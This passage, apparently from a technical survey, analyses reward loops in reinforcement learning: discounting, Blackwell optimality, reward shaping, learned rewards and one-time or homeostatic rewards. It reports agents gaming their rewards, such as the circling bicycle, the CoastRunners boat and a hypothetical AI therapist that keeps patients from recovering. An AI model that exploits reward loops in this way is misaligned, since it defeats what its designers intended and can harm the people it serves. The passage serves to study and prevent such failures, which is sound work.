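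Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning a stationary policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the path-cycle formula. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many stationary policies and states, there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies change places. The policy that is best just above that value stays best as γ approaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that, by the same argument, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best stationary policy. The example with the goal has three segments, and its Blackwell-optimal policy is to loop.

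Grand-Clément and Petrik noticed that the definition is easy to misread. In their example, an agent chooses once between three actions with these values:

- a₁: 1
- a₂: 6γ − 8γ²
- a₃: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Action a₁ is best up to γ = 1/4, a₂ from 1/4 to 1/2, and a₁ again from 1/2 onwards, so a₁ is Blackwell-optimal. But at γ = 3/4, a₃ ties with a₁, both with a value of exactly 1, and an algorithm that solves the problem there might return a₃, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor, defined as the point above which every best policy is Blackwell-optimal, is therefore 3/4 in this example.

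### How close to 1 is close enough

If the Blackwell discount factor were known, one could find a perfectly patient agent's policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a slightly higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived an upper bound on this factor for any finite MDP with rational rewards and probabilities. They treat the largest γ below 1 at which two policies' values cross as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, then apply a known lower bound on the distance between distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients.

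The bound is extremely loose, guaranteeing only that the 13-cell corridor's Blackwell discount factor is below 1 by more than about 10⁻²⁶⁹. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives much tighter bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. In the corridor, these bounds guarantee the best average reward for any γ above 0.99987 and Blackwell optimality for any γ above 0.99999. The corridor's real threshold for both is about 0.791, because above that the agent heads for cell 10 from every starting cell.

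In any deterministic world with n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W, a value of 1/(1−γ) proportional to Wn³ is enough to guarantee the best average reward. A two-step loop shows why W matters. Suppose the loop gives a reward of −1,000 on the first step and 1,001 on the second, and the agent can instead do nothing forever for a reward of 0. The loop averages 0.5 per step, but it is worth entering only if 1,001γ > 1,000, so γ must exceed 0.999.

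Full Blackwell optimality can require a discount factor even closer to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic worlds in which the necessary 1/(1−γ) grows faster than any fixed power of n. In each world, the agent's only choice is between doing nothing and going round one loop whose gains and losses almost cancel.

With random transitions, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) that an agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. In one example, restated here for an agent that maximises reward, the agent can do nothing or take a reward of 1. Each time it takes the reward, it has a one in ten chance of moving to the first of four intermediate states. From each of these it moves one state further with the same chance and otherwise returns to the start. After the fourth it enters a state that gives a reward of −1 per step forever. An agent that keeps taking the reward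 is certain to end up there eventually, but the chance per attempt is only one in 100,000. The less patient agent enters the loop in this case. With γ = 0.9999 it keeps taking the reward, and only an agent with γ above about 0.99999 leaves it alone.

Setting γ too high can also cause problems in practice. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that when γ is extremely close to 1, a computer with limited numerical precision can distinguish policies by their average reward, and perhaps by their early rewards, but may miss the finer differences that Blackwell optimality depends on. The paper recommends a γ at or above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1, advice that is hard to follow when the threshold is unknown.

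### Plans that the agent never carries out

So far, an agent that loops has also planned to loop, because with weights γ^t the weight for a delay of a + b steps is the weight for a times the weight for b. When a step passes, the weights of all the remaining rewards grow by the same factor, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains that hyperbolic weights, such as 1/(1 + delay), lack this property, so Bellman's principle fails for them.

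Hyperbolic weights are a common model of human choice. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. With a weight of 1/(1 + days), the $110 is worth 3.44 at first and the $100 is worth 3.23. After 30 days of waiting, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100, so the preference reverses.

Such a reversal can repeat forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent with a moving two-step horizon, which gives full weight to the present reward and the next one and none to later ones. At each step the agent can go right for nothing or go up and collect a single reward. The reward for going up is 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on.

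On the first step, going up is worth 1/2, while going right and then up is worth 2/3. The agent goes right, intending to go up next. On the second step, going up is worth 2/3, but waiting until the third step to go up is worth 3/4, so the agent goes right again. Going up is always worth more one step later, so the agent goes right forever and collects no reward.

An agent with a discount factor waits too, but it eventually goes up. At γ = 0.9, going up on the first four steps is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so the agent goes up on the third step. At γ = 0.999, it waits until the 31st. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date also carries out its plan. If the date is the fifth step, it goes up then and gets 5/6. The failure to carry out the plan comes from a horizon that moves forward with the agent.

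An agent can also postpone in a finite world, where rewards don't keep growing. Suppose a job gives a reward of −10 on the day the agent does it and +16 the next day, and the agent weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d).

| Day on which the agent does the job | Value as seen today |
|---|---|
| Today | −10 + 16/2 = −2.00 |
| Tomorrow | −10/2 + 16/3 = 0.33 |
| In two days | −10/3 + 16/4 = 0.67 |
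| In three days | −10/4 + 16/5 = 0.70 |
| In four days | −10/5 + 16/6 = 0.67 |

The best plan is to do the job in three days. The table will be the same tomorrow, so the best plan will again be to do it three days later. With ordinary discounting, doing the job after k days is worth γᵏ(16γ − 10). This value is highest at k = 0 if 16γ > 10 and is never positive otherwise, so the agent either does the job today or never plans to do it.

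By the pigeonhole argument, the agent that postpones the job still ends up in a cycle, but none of its plans includes that cycle. Anyone who read its plans would expect it to finish the job within three days.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent, meaning that it never changes its plan in any environment, if and only if its discount weights at each later time are a rescaled copy of the weights it started with. If the weights depend only on the delay, a time-consistent agent's weights must be powers of some γ, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

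An agent can also become more patient with age while remaining consistent. Suppose it weights a reward at time t by 1/t², counting t from the start of its life. In the earlier example, it heads for the goal if it reaches the choice between loop and goal at time 100, but loops forever if it arrives at time 400. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, shows that for very general weightings, the normalised discounted value late in life equals the long-run average reward whenever both converge.

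One answer to inconsistency is for the agent to foresee its own changes of mind, which *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) calls being sophisticated. Its example is a smoker choosing when to quit. Another answer, from Lattimore and Hutter, is to treat the agent at each time step as a separate player and look for a policy from which no single player wants to depart. The agent with the two-step horizon has exactly two such policies. It can go up on every odd step and collect 1/2 at once, or go up on every even step and collect 2/3. Both are better than nothing, but the theory doesn't determine which one the players will follow.

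The other answer is to stay close to consistent weights. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is at most about the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in γ therefore cause little loss. Cutting off ordinary discounted planning at a fixed depth also causes little loss if the depth is large, but a horizon of two steps is far too short.

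### Whether patience makes looping more likely

Raising the discount factor makes an agent less likely to settle for a poor loop nearby, and eventually makes it prefer any loop with a positive average reward to an ending with no further reward. At intermediate values there is no general rule. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any division of the range from 0 to 1 into an odd number of intervals, there is a deterministic environment in which two policies alternate as the only optimal one from each interval to the next. In their construction, the agent chooses once between a fixed reward of 1 and a sequence of gains and losses whose discounted value crosses 1 at each boundary between intervals.

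With one loop and one distant goal, the pattern is simpler. The agent loops when γ is low or high, and it finishes at intermediate values only if the goal reward is large enough. If a four-step lap gives a reward of 1 and the goal is ten steps away, the goal reward needed to make the agent finish is lowest at a γ of about 0.92, where it must exceed about 8.1. With a goal reward of 8, the agent therefore loops at every discount factor.

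## Loops created by bonus rewards and proxy rewards

Designers usually create reward loops by accident, most often by adding a bonus. If the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent that starts out acting at random may never reach it and so has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, and the agent may be able to collect some of these repeatedly.

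### A bicycle, a ball, a boat and a television

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides named after the paper they discuss, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their finding that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each circle it earned the bonus while approaching the goal and was not penalised for riding away again. Later accounts often describe the bicycle as circling the goal instead.

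The earlier paper, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), reports a similar story from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a soccer-playing robot. Because possession matters in soccer, they gave a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This anecdote comes from a personal communication and includes no figures.

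In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners, in which players are supposed to finish a boat race but earn points by hitting targets along the course. These points were part of the game's own scoring, not an added bonus. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

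The "noisy TV" is a loop for agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewards them for observations they fail to predict. The bonus fades in most places as the agent's predictions improve, but it never fades in front of a screen that shows random pictures. Suppose the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step and the bonus is the squared error. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its error is 0.25 every time, so watching forever earns a total discounted bonus of 2.5 at γ = 0.9, while a fully explored maze earns none. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 in a simulated maze with a television whose channel the agent could change. The agent learned the way to the goal much more slowly when the television was there.

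### The bicycle in four cells

Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle problem to a row of four cells with a goal at the right end. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the step from the fourth cell to the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right along the row. A step to the right then gives 2 and a step to the left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes right and comes back.

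Klassen treats the undiscounted case, in which the total from stepping back and forth has no upper limit. With discounting, the result depends on γ. From the first cell the two plans are worth:

| γ | Back and forth forever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.79 | 78.32 |
| 0.99 | 50.75 | 102.97 |
| 0.999 | 500.75 | 105.69 |

When γ is above about 0.995, the agent never goes to the goal. At γ = 0.9 the same bonus does no harm, so a designer who tests it with a low γ will not notice the loop.

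### Bonuses that cancel

The bonus fails because the agent doesn't have to give it back when it retreats. Ng and colleagues' remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays this bonus for a move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

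The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If there are finitely many states, the potentials are bounded, so γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows and the total converges to −Φ(s₀).

The bonuses change the agent's return from s₀ by the same amount whatever path it takes, so a loop gains no more from them than any other path. If transitions are random, averaging over paths gives the same result. Klassen points out that every policy's value from s shifts by −Φ(s), not only the best policy's, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

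If the four cells have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ = 0.9, the step from the first cell to the second earns a bonus of 2.7. The step back gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel. A lap that starts from a state with a positive potential has a negative total. Going from the second cell to the third and back gives 2.4 − 0.9 × 3.3 = −0.57. If the agent repeats this lap forever, the discounted total is −3, the same as for every other path from the second cell.

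If an episode ends at the goal after T steps, the formula leaves a term γᵀΦ(goal) that does not shrink to zero and differs between fast and slow routes. The designer therefore has to set the goal's potential to 0. The last step from the fourth cell then yields 100 − 9 = 91. This deduction doesn't discourage finishing, because the agent would lose the same 9 in discounted reward by staying in the fourth cell forever, at 0.9 per step.

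Klassen notes that the ideal potential is V*, the optimal value function. The shaped values are then zero everywhere under the best policy, and the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each step gives a reward of -1, and a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated that the agent gets about 0.8 cells closer to the goal per step, so they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. Such potentials cut learning time substantially.

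In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains why potential-based bonuses can speed up learning without changing the goal. An agent that receives these bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The bonuses therefore act as an initial guess that the agent can correct with experience.

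### When every loop pays nothing

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus may make the best policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the world. Some other bonuses do no harm, as the four cells at γ = 0.9 show, but only the potential form is safe without checking.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter converse for undiscounted rewards. Chen and colleagues train agents to gather evidence from a series of images. Each task consists of subgoals. A program checks which ones the agent has met, and progress is the share met so far, from 0 to 1. Let F(x, y) be the reward for a step that takes progress from x to y. Chen and colleagues call F loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of progress levels that ends where it began, and they prove that this holds if and only if F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for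 some function h.

One direction is the cancellation above without the γ. For the other, define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from 0 to x in one step, and consider two loops:

- 0 → x → 0 must pay zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- 0 → x → y → 0 must pay zero, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

The proof assumes that progress can jump between any two levels. The result also holds when only some moves between states are permitted, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. In that case, h(s) is the total reward along any route from a fixed starting state to s. All such routes must have the same total, because adding the same return route to each one makes a loop.

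A reward based on the level of progress at every step, rather than on changes in it, is not loop-neutral. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals and ten steps, and the last subgoal is the answer. An agent that meets four subgoals on the first step and never answers collects 10 × 0.8 = 8, while one that progresses evenly and answers on the tenth step collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5. Rewarding changes in progress gives them 0.8 and 1. This example, which follows Chen and colleagues' proof, compares a fast agent that never finishes with a slow one that does. Whether never answering is the best plan depends on what happens after the answer. If answering ends the episode, a fast agent that answers on the second step collects only 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. If the rewards continue until the tenth step, it collects 9.8, and finishing early is best.

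The difference in the paper's experiment was modest. A small vision-language model completed 25.8% of 500 tasks after training with rewards for changes in progress, 22.6% with rewards for the level of progress, and 23.8% with no progress reward. The paper attributes the gap to repeated rewards for the same subgoals, which is plausible, but completion rates alone cannot establish this. Rewarding changes also limits the effect of mistakes by the checking program. If its measurement of progress is never wrong by more than some amount, the total reward for an episode is wrong by at most twice that amount. When the level is rewarded, the error can grow with every step.

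### A plain difference in a discounted problem

Chen and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, so a plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is correct for them. A designer who copies it into a discounted problem leaves a loop open. The plain difference can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1−γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is potential-based, so it does not affect the choice of policy. The remaining term is a reward of (1−γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which is larger in states with higher potential. In the four-cell example with γ = 0.9, stepping right gives a reward of 3, and stepping back one step later gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7. Each lap therefore gains 0.3, and repeating the lap forever gives a discounted return of 1.58.

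That is small compared with a goal reward of 100. With a smaller reward, the error can determine what the agent does. Suppose the goal reward is 5, the goal's potential is 0, and the agent is in the fourth cell, where the potential is 9 and it can stay without penalty.

| Bonus | Go to the goal | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 5 − 9 = −4 | −9 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 5 − 9 = −4 | 0 |

With the plain difference, the agent waits beside the goal forever at every discount factor below 1. The reward for waiting gets smaller as γ rises, but the agent collects it over a longer horizon.

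The total value of the lingering rewards can never exceed the highest potential. Their weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits. The original bonus of 3, by contrast, made the loop worth 500 at γ = 0.999 and ten times as much at 0.9999. A plain difference is therefore most dangerous when the potentials are large compared with the reward for the task. The opposite mistake, using the discounted formula in an undiscounted sum, subtracts (1−γ)Φ from the agent's reward for each step in a state with potential Φ, which drives it away from promising states.

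### Bonuses written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write the bonuses. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python and trained agents on them with PPO, mostly in small grid worlds. In one eight-by-eight grid, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without any bonus and in 58.3% on average with a reward function that the model wrote in one attempt. The standard deviation across runs was 47 percentage points, so some runs succeeded nearly always and others nearly never. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, and estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance (interval 66% to 100%).

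In one of the failures, the agent went in circles, as the bicycle agent had. The reward function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent collected a high reward but succeeded only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so earning 0.02 per step indefinitely has a discounted value of 2, or about 1.5 if a quarter of the steps are turns. The environment gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Circling was therefore probably worth more than finishing, which points to a fault in the reward function rather than the training.

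Wang and colleagues did not require the generated functions to take the potential-based form, and the functions left out the discount correction. The researchers ran a short trial, checked for warning signs such as a high reward with a success rate below 20%, and asked the model to revise its function. Success in the key-and-door world rose to 97.6%, but the warnings may have contributed little. When the model received a fixed list of common mistakes and the raw trial results instead, success reached 87.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the first prompt already contained the list and a full description of the environment, first attempts averaged 79.2% for Haiku and 99.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision then produced no gain across three models and two tasks that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

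High reward with low success is also an unreliable sign of a loop. Simulated running tasks with no success criterion always recorded a success rate of zero, so the check for this pattern raised an alarm in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Rewards learned from human choices

A designer can have a program infer a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one. People see pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and the program looks for a reward function that gives the chosen clips higher total reward. But people may choose a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that people compare the reward within each clip plus the value V* of its last state, while the program fits the reward function as if they compared only the reward within each clip.

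In their three-state world, described earlier, the goal gives M and the agent leaves the common state with a small probability ε per step. The intermediate state really costs 1 per step. An agent that stays there forever averages −1, the worst possible result in this world. Marklund and colleagues rank policies by average reward, so V* here means how much more total reward a state leads to than the long-run average would. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy averages 0.97 per step, and setting the value of the common state to zero gives:

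| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.06 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 |

The intermediate state itself gives a negative reward, but its value is almost as high as the goal's because the goal is one step away.

Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and an added constant, it equals (1−β) times the true reward plus β times V*. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any fixed minimum degree above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the policy that is best under the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever. The proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, which are much stricter than necessary. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a β of just over 2% is enough, although the proof would require an M above 20,000. At that β, the learned reward for the intermediate state is only about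 1 per step, while the goal is worth 100.

Theorem 2 shows how conflation arises. Suppose people compare one-step clips that start from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. Both clips contain the starting state's reward, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two states where the clips end. The program has no term for value, so it records the difference in value as reward. The reward it learns is V* plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1.

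Theorem 3 shows that an agent maximising this learned reward stays in the intermediate state for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1+ε+ε²)/(1−ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. In the example, staying earns 97.06 per step under the learned reward, while looping through the goal earns 1.92. Under the true reward, staying earns −1 and looping earns 0.97.

Whether a discounted agent stays in the intermediate state or goes on to the goal also depends on γ. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20 in the intermediate state instead of −1. The agent then stays only if γ is above about 0.96, so with γ = 0.9 it goes on to the goal. With the fully conflated reward from Theorem 2, it stays at any γ above about 0.02.

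The values in the table would have been harmless as potentials. Klassen recommends V* as the ideal potential, and V* causes trouble only when the agent receives it as the reward itself. Marklund and colleagues cite a related result from Knox and others that a reward equal to the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, leaves the best policies unchanged. In a discounted problem, that advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus with Φ = V*. Knox and others also found that agents did poorly in practice when the learned advantage was only approximate.

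Marklund and colleagues argue that an environment is sensitive to conflation when it has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and some high-value states that it can visit often but that give well below the average reward. They prove the result only for the three-state world and support the wider claim with cases. Two come from experiments by Ibarz and others (2018) with learned rewards in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game and all further reward, but the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely, and it stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right beneath a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Another case, which is hypothetical, is an AI therapist for compulsive behaviour that learns to reward short periods of abstention. A cured patient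 leaves, so the therapist does best by prompting short abstentions without ever building up to longer ones.

The theorems also assume that people know V* and value a state by what the best policy would do from there. Someone who had watched the agent stand on the ladder for several minutes might stop choosing clips that end on the ladder, but the model doesn't account for this change. For longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to mix reward and value and lead to the same outcome, but Theorems 2 and 3 cover only single steps.

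### Loops that shaping theory leaves in place

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, including any that loop. In the boat race, the targets are the original reward. Adding a potential for progress along the course would shift every policy's value at the starting line by the same amount, so circling in the lagoon would still have a higher value than finishing. To remove that loop, the designer has to change the reward for hitting targets, for instance by capping it. Shaping doesn't help with a conflated reward either, because the learned function has replaced the true reward, and adding a potential to it preserves the wrong policy.

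The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy that shaping preserves. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential only changes the agent's starting estimates, for better or worse. Metoyer's agents with the reset action rarely learned to reach the goal, although their reward already favoured it. Bonuses that aren't potential-based have similar limits. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to move a ball out of the way before it can use a key and a door. No method got above 0.8% success on this task, including bonuses written and tuned by hand.

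## One-time, terminal and bounded rewards

If shaping still leaves a loop that the agent can repeat for reward, the designer can limit the reward from repeating it by giving each reward only once, ending the episode at the goal, or tying the reward to a need that the agent can satisfy.

### Recording what the agent has taken

A one-time reward breaks the Markov assumption unless the state records whether the agent has already received it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. The agent starts in s₀, where one action leads to s₁ with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. In s₁ it can stay or go back to s₀. Only the first arrival in s₁ gives a reward. Adding a bit that records whether the agent has been in s₁ before turns the two states into four, only one of which gives a reward.

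If the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the start state has a value of 0.82. If s₁ instead gave its reward at every step, the agent would stay there forever and the start state would have a value of 8.18.

With n one-time rewards, the state needs n extra bits to record which have been taken, so there can be up to 2ⁿ times as many states. The 13-cell corridor with three rewards grows to at most 104 states, and a world with 20 rewards can grow by a factor of about a million. Some combinations of taken and untaken rewards may be impossible. An agent that starts in cell 3 of the corridor cannot reach the reward in cell 10 without first taking the one in cell 4, so only six of the eight combinations can occur.

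In the enlarged world, every cycle gives zero reward, because a bit can change from "not taken" to "taken" but never back. If the agent returns to an earlier state, all its bits must be the same as before, so it took no rewards on the way. The pigeonhole argument still applies, so the agent ends in a cycle, but it gets no reward there.

This also changes which rewards the agent leaves behind. In the original corridor, an agent that starts in cell 3 with γ = 0.9 never collects the reward in cell 0, because it stays at cell 10. If all three rewards are one-time, the possible routes compare as follows:

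| Order of collection | Value from cell 3 |
|---|---|
| Cell 4, cell 10, cell 0 | 0.9 + 5 × 0.9⁷ + 0.9¹⁷ = 3.46 |
| Cell 4, cell 0, cell 10 | 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9¹⁵ = 2.52 |
| Cell 0, cell 4, cell 10 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ + 5 × 0.9¹³ = 2.48 |

The agent goes to cell 10 first, then walks back for the reward in cell 0 because nothing else is left to earn. With one-time rewards, an optimal policy collects each reward exactly once in any deterministic world without step costs where the agent can always reach every reward. An agent that stopped early would be in a cycle worth zero, while walking d steps to a remaining reward r is worth γᵈr, which is positive. This differs from the result of Bertram and colleagues, who found that an agent collects some rewards once and others forever.

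### The cost of planning without loops

One-time rewards remove the loops but make planning harder. Fast algorithms can find a good cycle when rewards repeat, but an agent with one-time rewards has to choose an order in which to visit many places. For example, collecting a reward in each of n cells within n−1 steps requires a path that visits every cell exactly once, and no fast general method is known for finding one.

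In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study a wider class of rewards with diminishing returns, where a visit adds less value if the agent has already seen similar places. A drone surveying gorilla nests, for instance, gathers little new information by flying over an area next to one it has just covered. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total across this class, even in deterministic environments. The theorem is a worst-case result for the whole class, which includes plain one-time rewards as its simplest members.

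Prajapat and colleagues show that if the world is deterministic and the start is fixed, a policy that sees only the agent's position and the time can do as well as one that remembers everything. The difficulty is in finding such a policy. Their algorithm avoids the enlarged state space by adjusting the policy in proportion to what each later step adds to the places already visited, but it has performance guarantees only in special cases.

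Thiébaux and colleagues address the size problem differently, by creating an enlarged state only when the search reaches it. The designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a formula in temporal logic, and a program translates the formula into extra state information while it plans.

### Bonuses that the agent receives once per episode

In practice, a designer often keeps the record in the reward program and clears it when a new episode begins. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) do this in *ELLA* to train agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key". A classifier detects when the agent has completed a simpler subtask, such as going to the red ball, and the agent receives a bonus λ for each subtask at most once per episode. They cite the circling bicycle as the failure they want to avoid.

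The limit alone is not enough, because an agent might still prefer collecting all the bonuses to finishing the task. Mirchandani and colleagues add two rules:

- If the agent succeeds, the final reward falls by the value of all its earlier bonuses, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 received ten steps before the end costs 0.1/0.9¹⁰ = 0.29 at the end. A successful episode therefore has the same return as without bonuses.
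- If the agent fails, it keeps the bonuses, but λ must be below γᴴr/k, where H is the time limit, r the reward for finishing at the last possible step and k the number of subtasks. All k bonuses together are then worth less than even the latest success.

They could have cancelled the bonuses after failures as well, but then an agent that had never succeeded would have received no guidance. The size limit can be severe. One of their tasks has 128 steps, 36 subtasks and a reward that falls from 20 for immediate success to 2 at the last step, so with γ = 0.99, λ would have to be below about 0.015. They therefore relax the limit when they know that a good agent finishes sooner. The method sped up learning on several of six tasks, with three runs per task. It brought no gain where the subtasks were about as hard as the task itself, and little on a task with over 1.5 million different instructions.

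The reward functions in Wang and colleagues' experiments could also keep a memory within each episode, but the agent observed only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, which did not include this memory. Such an agent may be unable to tell whether a reward is still available. The proof that no cycle gives any reward also requires that nobody can clear the record of which rewards have been taken. If the agent has an action that sets all the bits back to "not taken", a cycle that includes this action yields every reward again.

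### What ending the episode leaves in place

A terminal state removes every loop that passes through it, along with all later rewards. Loops that avoid it remain, and they can become more attractive by comparison. Suppose the designer makes cell 10 of the original corridor terminal, so that the episode ends when the agent gets the reward of 5. Cells 0 and 4 still give their rewards repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, stepping back and forth at cell 4 is worth 5.26, while collecting the reward at cell 4 once and then walking to cell 10 is worth 1 + 0.9⁶ × 5 = 3.66.

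The agent now stays at cell 4 and never finishes, although it went to cell 10 when the final reward repeated. The final reward would have to exceed about 8.0 for the agent to finish, or about 52 at γ = 0.99.

Even small rewards can give an agent an incentive to delay finishing. By the earlier rule for a loop and a final goal, an agent that can finish now for a reward G does better to wait if waiting yields more than (1−γ)G per step. With G = 1 and γ = 0.99, any reward above 0.01 per step is enough. If the episode also has a time limit, the best plan is to wait until the last moment and then finish. Giving a negative reward at each step removes this incentive but can create an incentive to end the episode early. Suppose each step gives −1, the goal gives 5 and is ten steps away, and an exit that gives 0 is two steps away. Without discounting, the total reward is −5 for going to the goal and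 −2 for going to the exit, so the agent takes the exit.

Combining a terminal goal with one-time rewards limits the delay. In the corridor with both changes, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the reward in cell 4 on its way to cell 10 and finishes after seven steps. With γ above about 0.97, it first walks to cell 0 and finishes after 13 steps. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that one-time bonuses in general stop the reward from accumulating but can still change which path the agent prefers.

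### Drive and relief

A third design copies hunger. Food is valuable to a hungry animal and worth little to a full one, so the same meal cannot keep its value when repeated. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward function as a model of animal behaviour. An internal state lists quantities such as glucose and temperature, each with a setpoint, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the internal state is from the setpoints, and the reward is the relief, or fall in drive:

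r = D(before) − D(after)

If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, a meal that takes an animal from five units below the setpoint to the setpoint gives a reward of 25. A larger meal that leaves the animal two units above the setpoint gives only 25 − 4 = 21.

The rewards cancel along a path just as shaping bonuses do, so without discounting the total relief is the first drive minus the last. Since drive is never negative, the total cannot exceed the starting drive. With discounting, the return is

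D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

and the same cap holds. The formula also gives Keramati and Gutkin's main result, that maximising discounted relief is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future drives. For this they need γ below 1. At γ = 1 the second term vanishes, and an agent that nearly starves before eating earns as much as one that eats at once.

Positive reward cycles can still exist. Suppose the drive is 1, an action lowers it to 0, and it returns to 1 on the next step. At γ = 0.9, each lap gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and repeating the lap forever gives a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.81) = 0.53. As γ approaches 1, this value falls towards 0.5, whereas the value of an ordinary loop with a positive average reward grows without limit.

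The cap disappears if any part of the reward does not depend on the drive. Keramati and Gutkin use such a term, T, to model overeating of very palatable food. If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and each bite adds one unit, a T of 5 keeps a short-sighted agent eating until it is two units above its setpoint. In their simulations, agents with this term settled above the setpoint and ate more than agents without it.

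### Why bounded objectives might be safer

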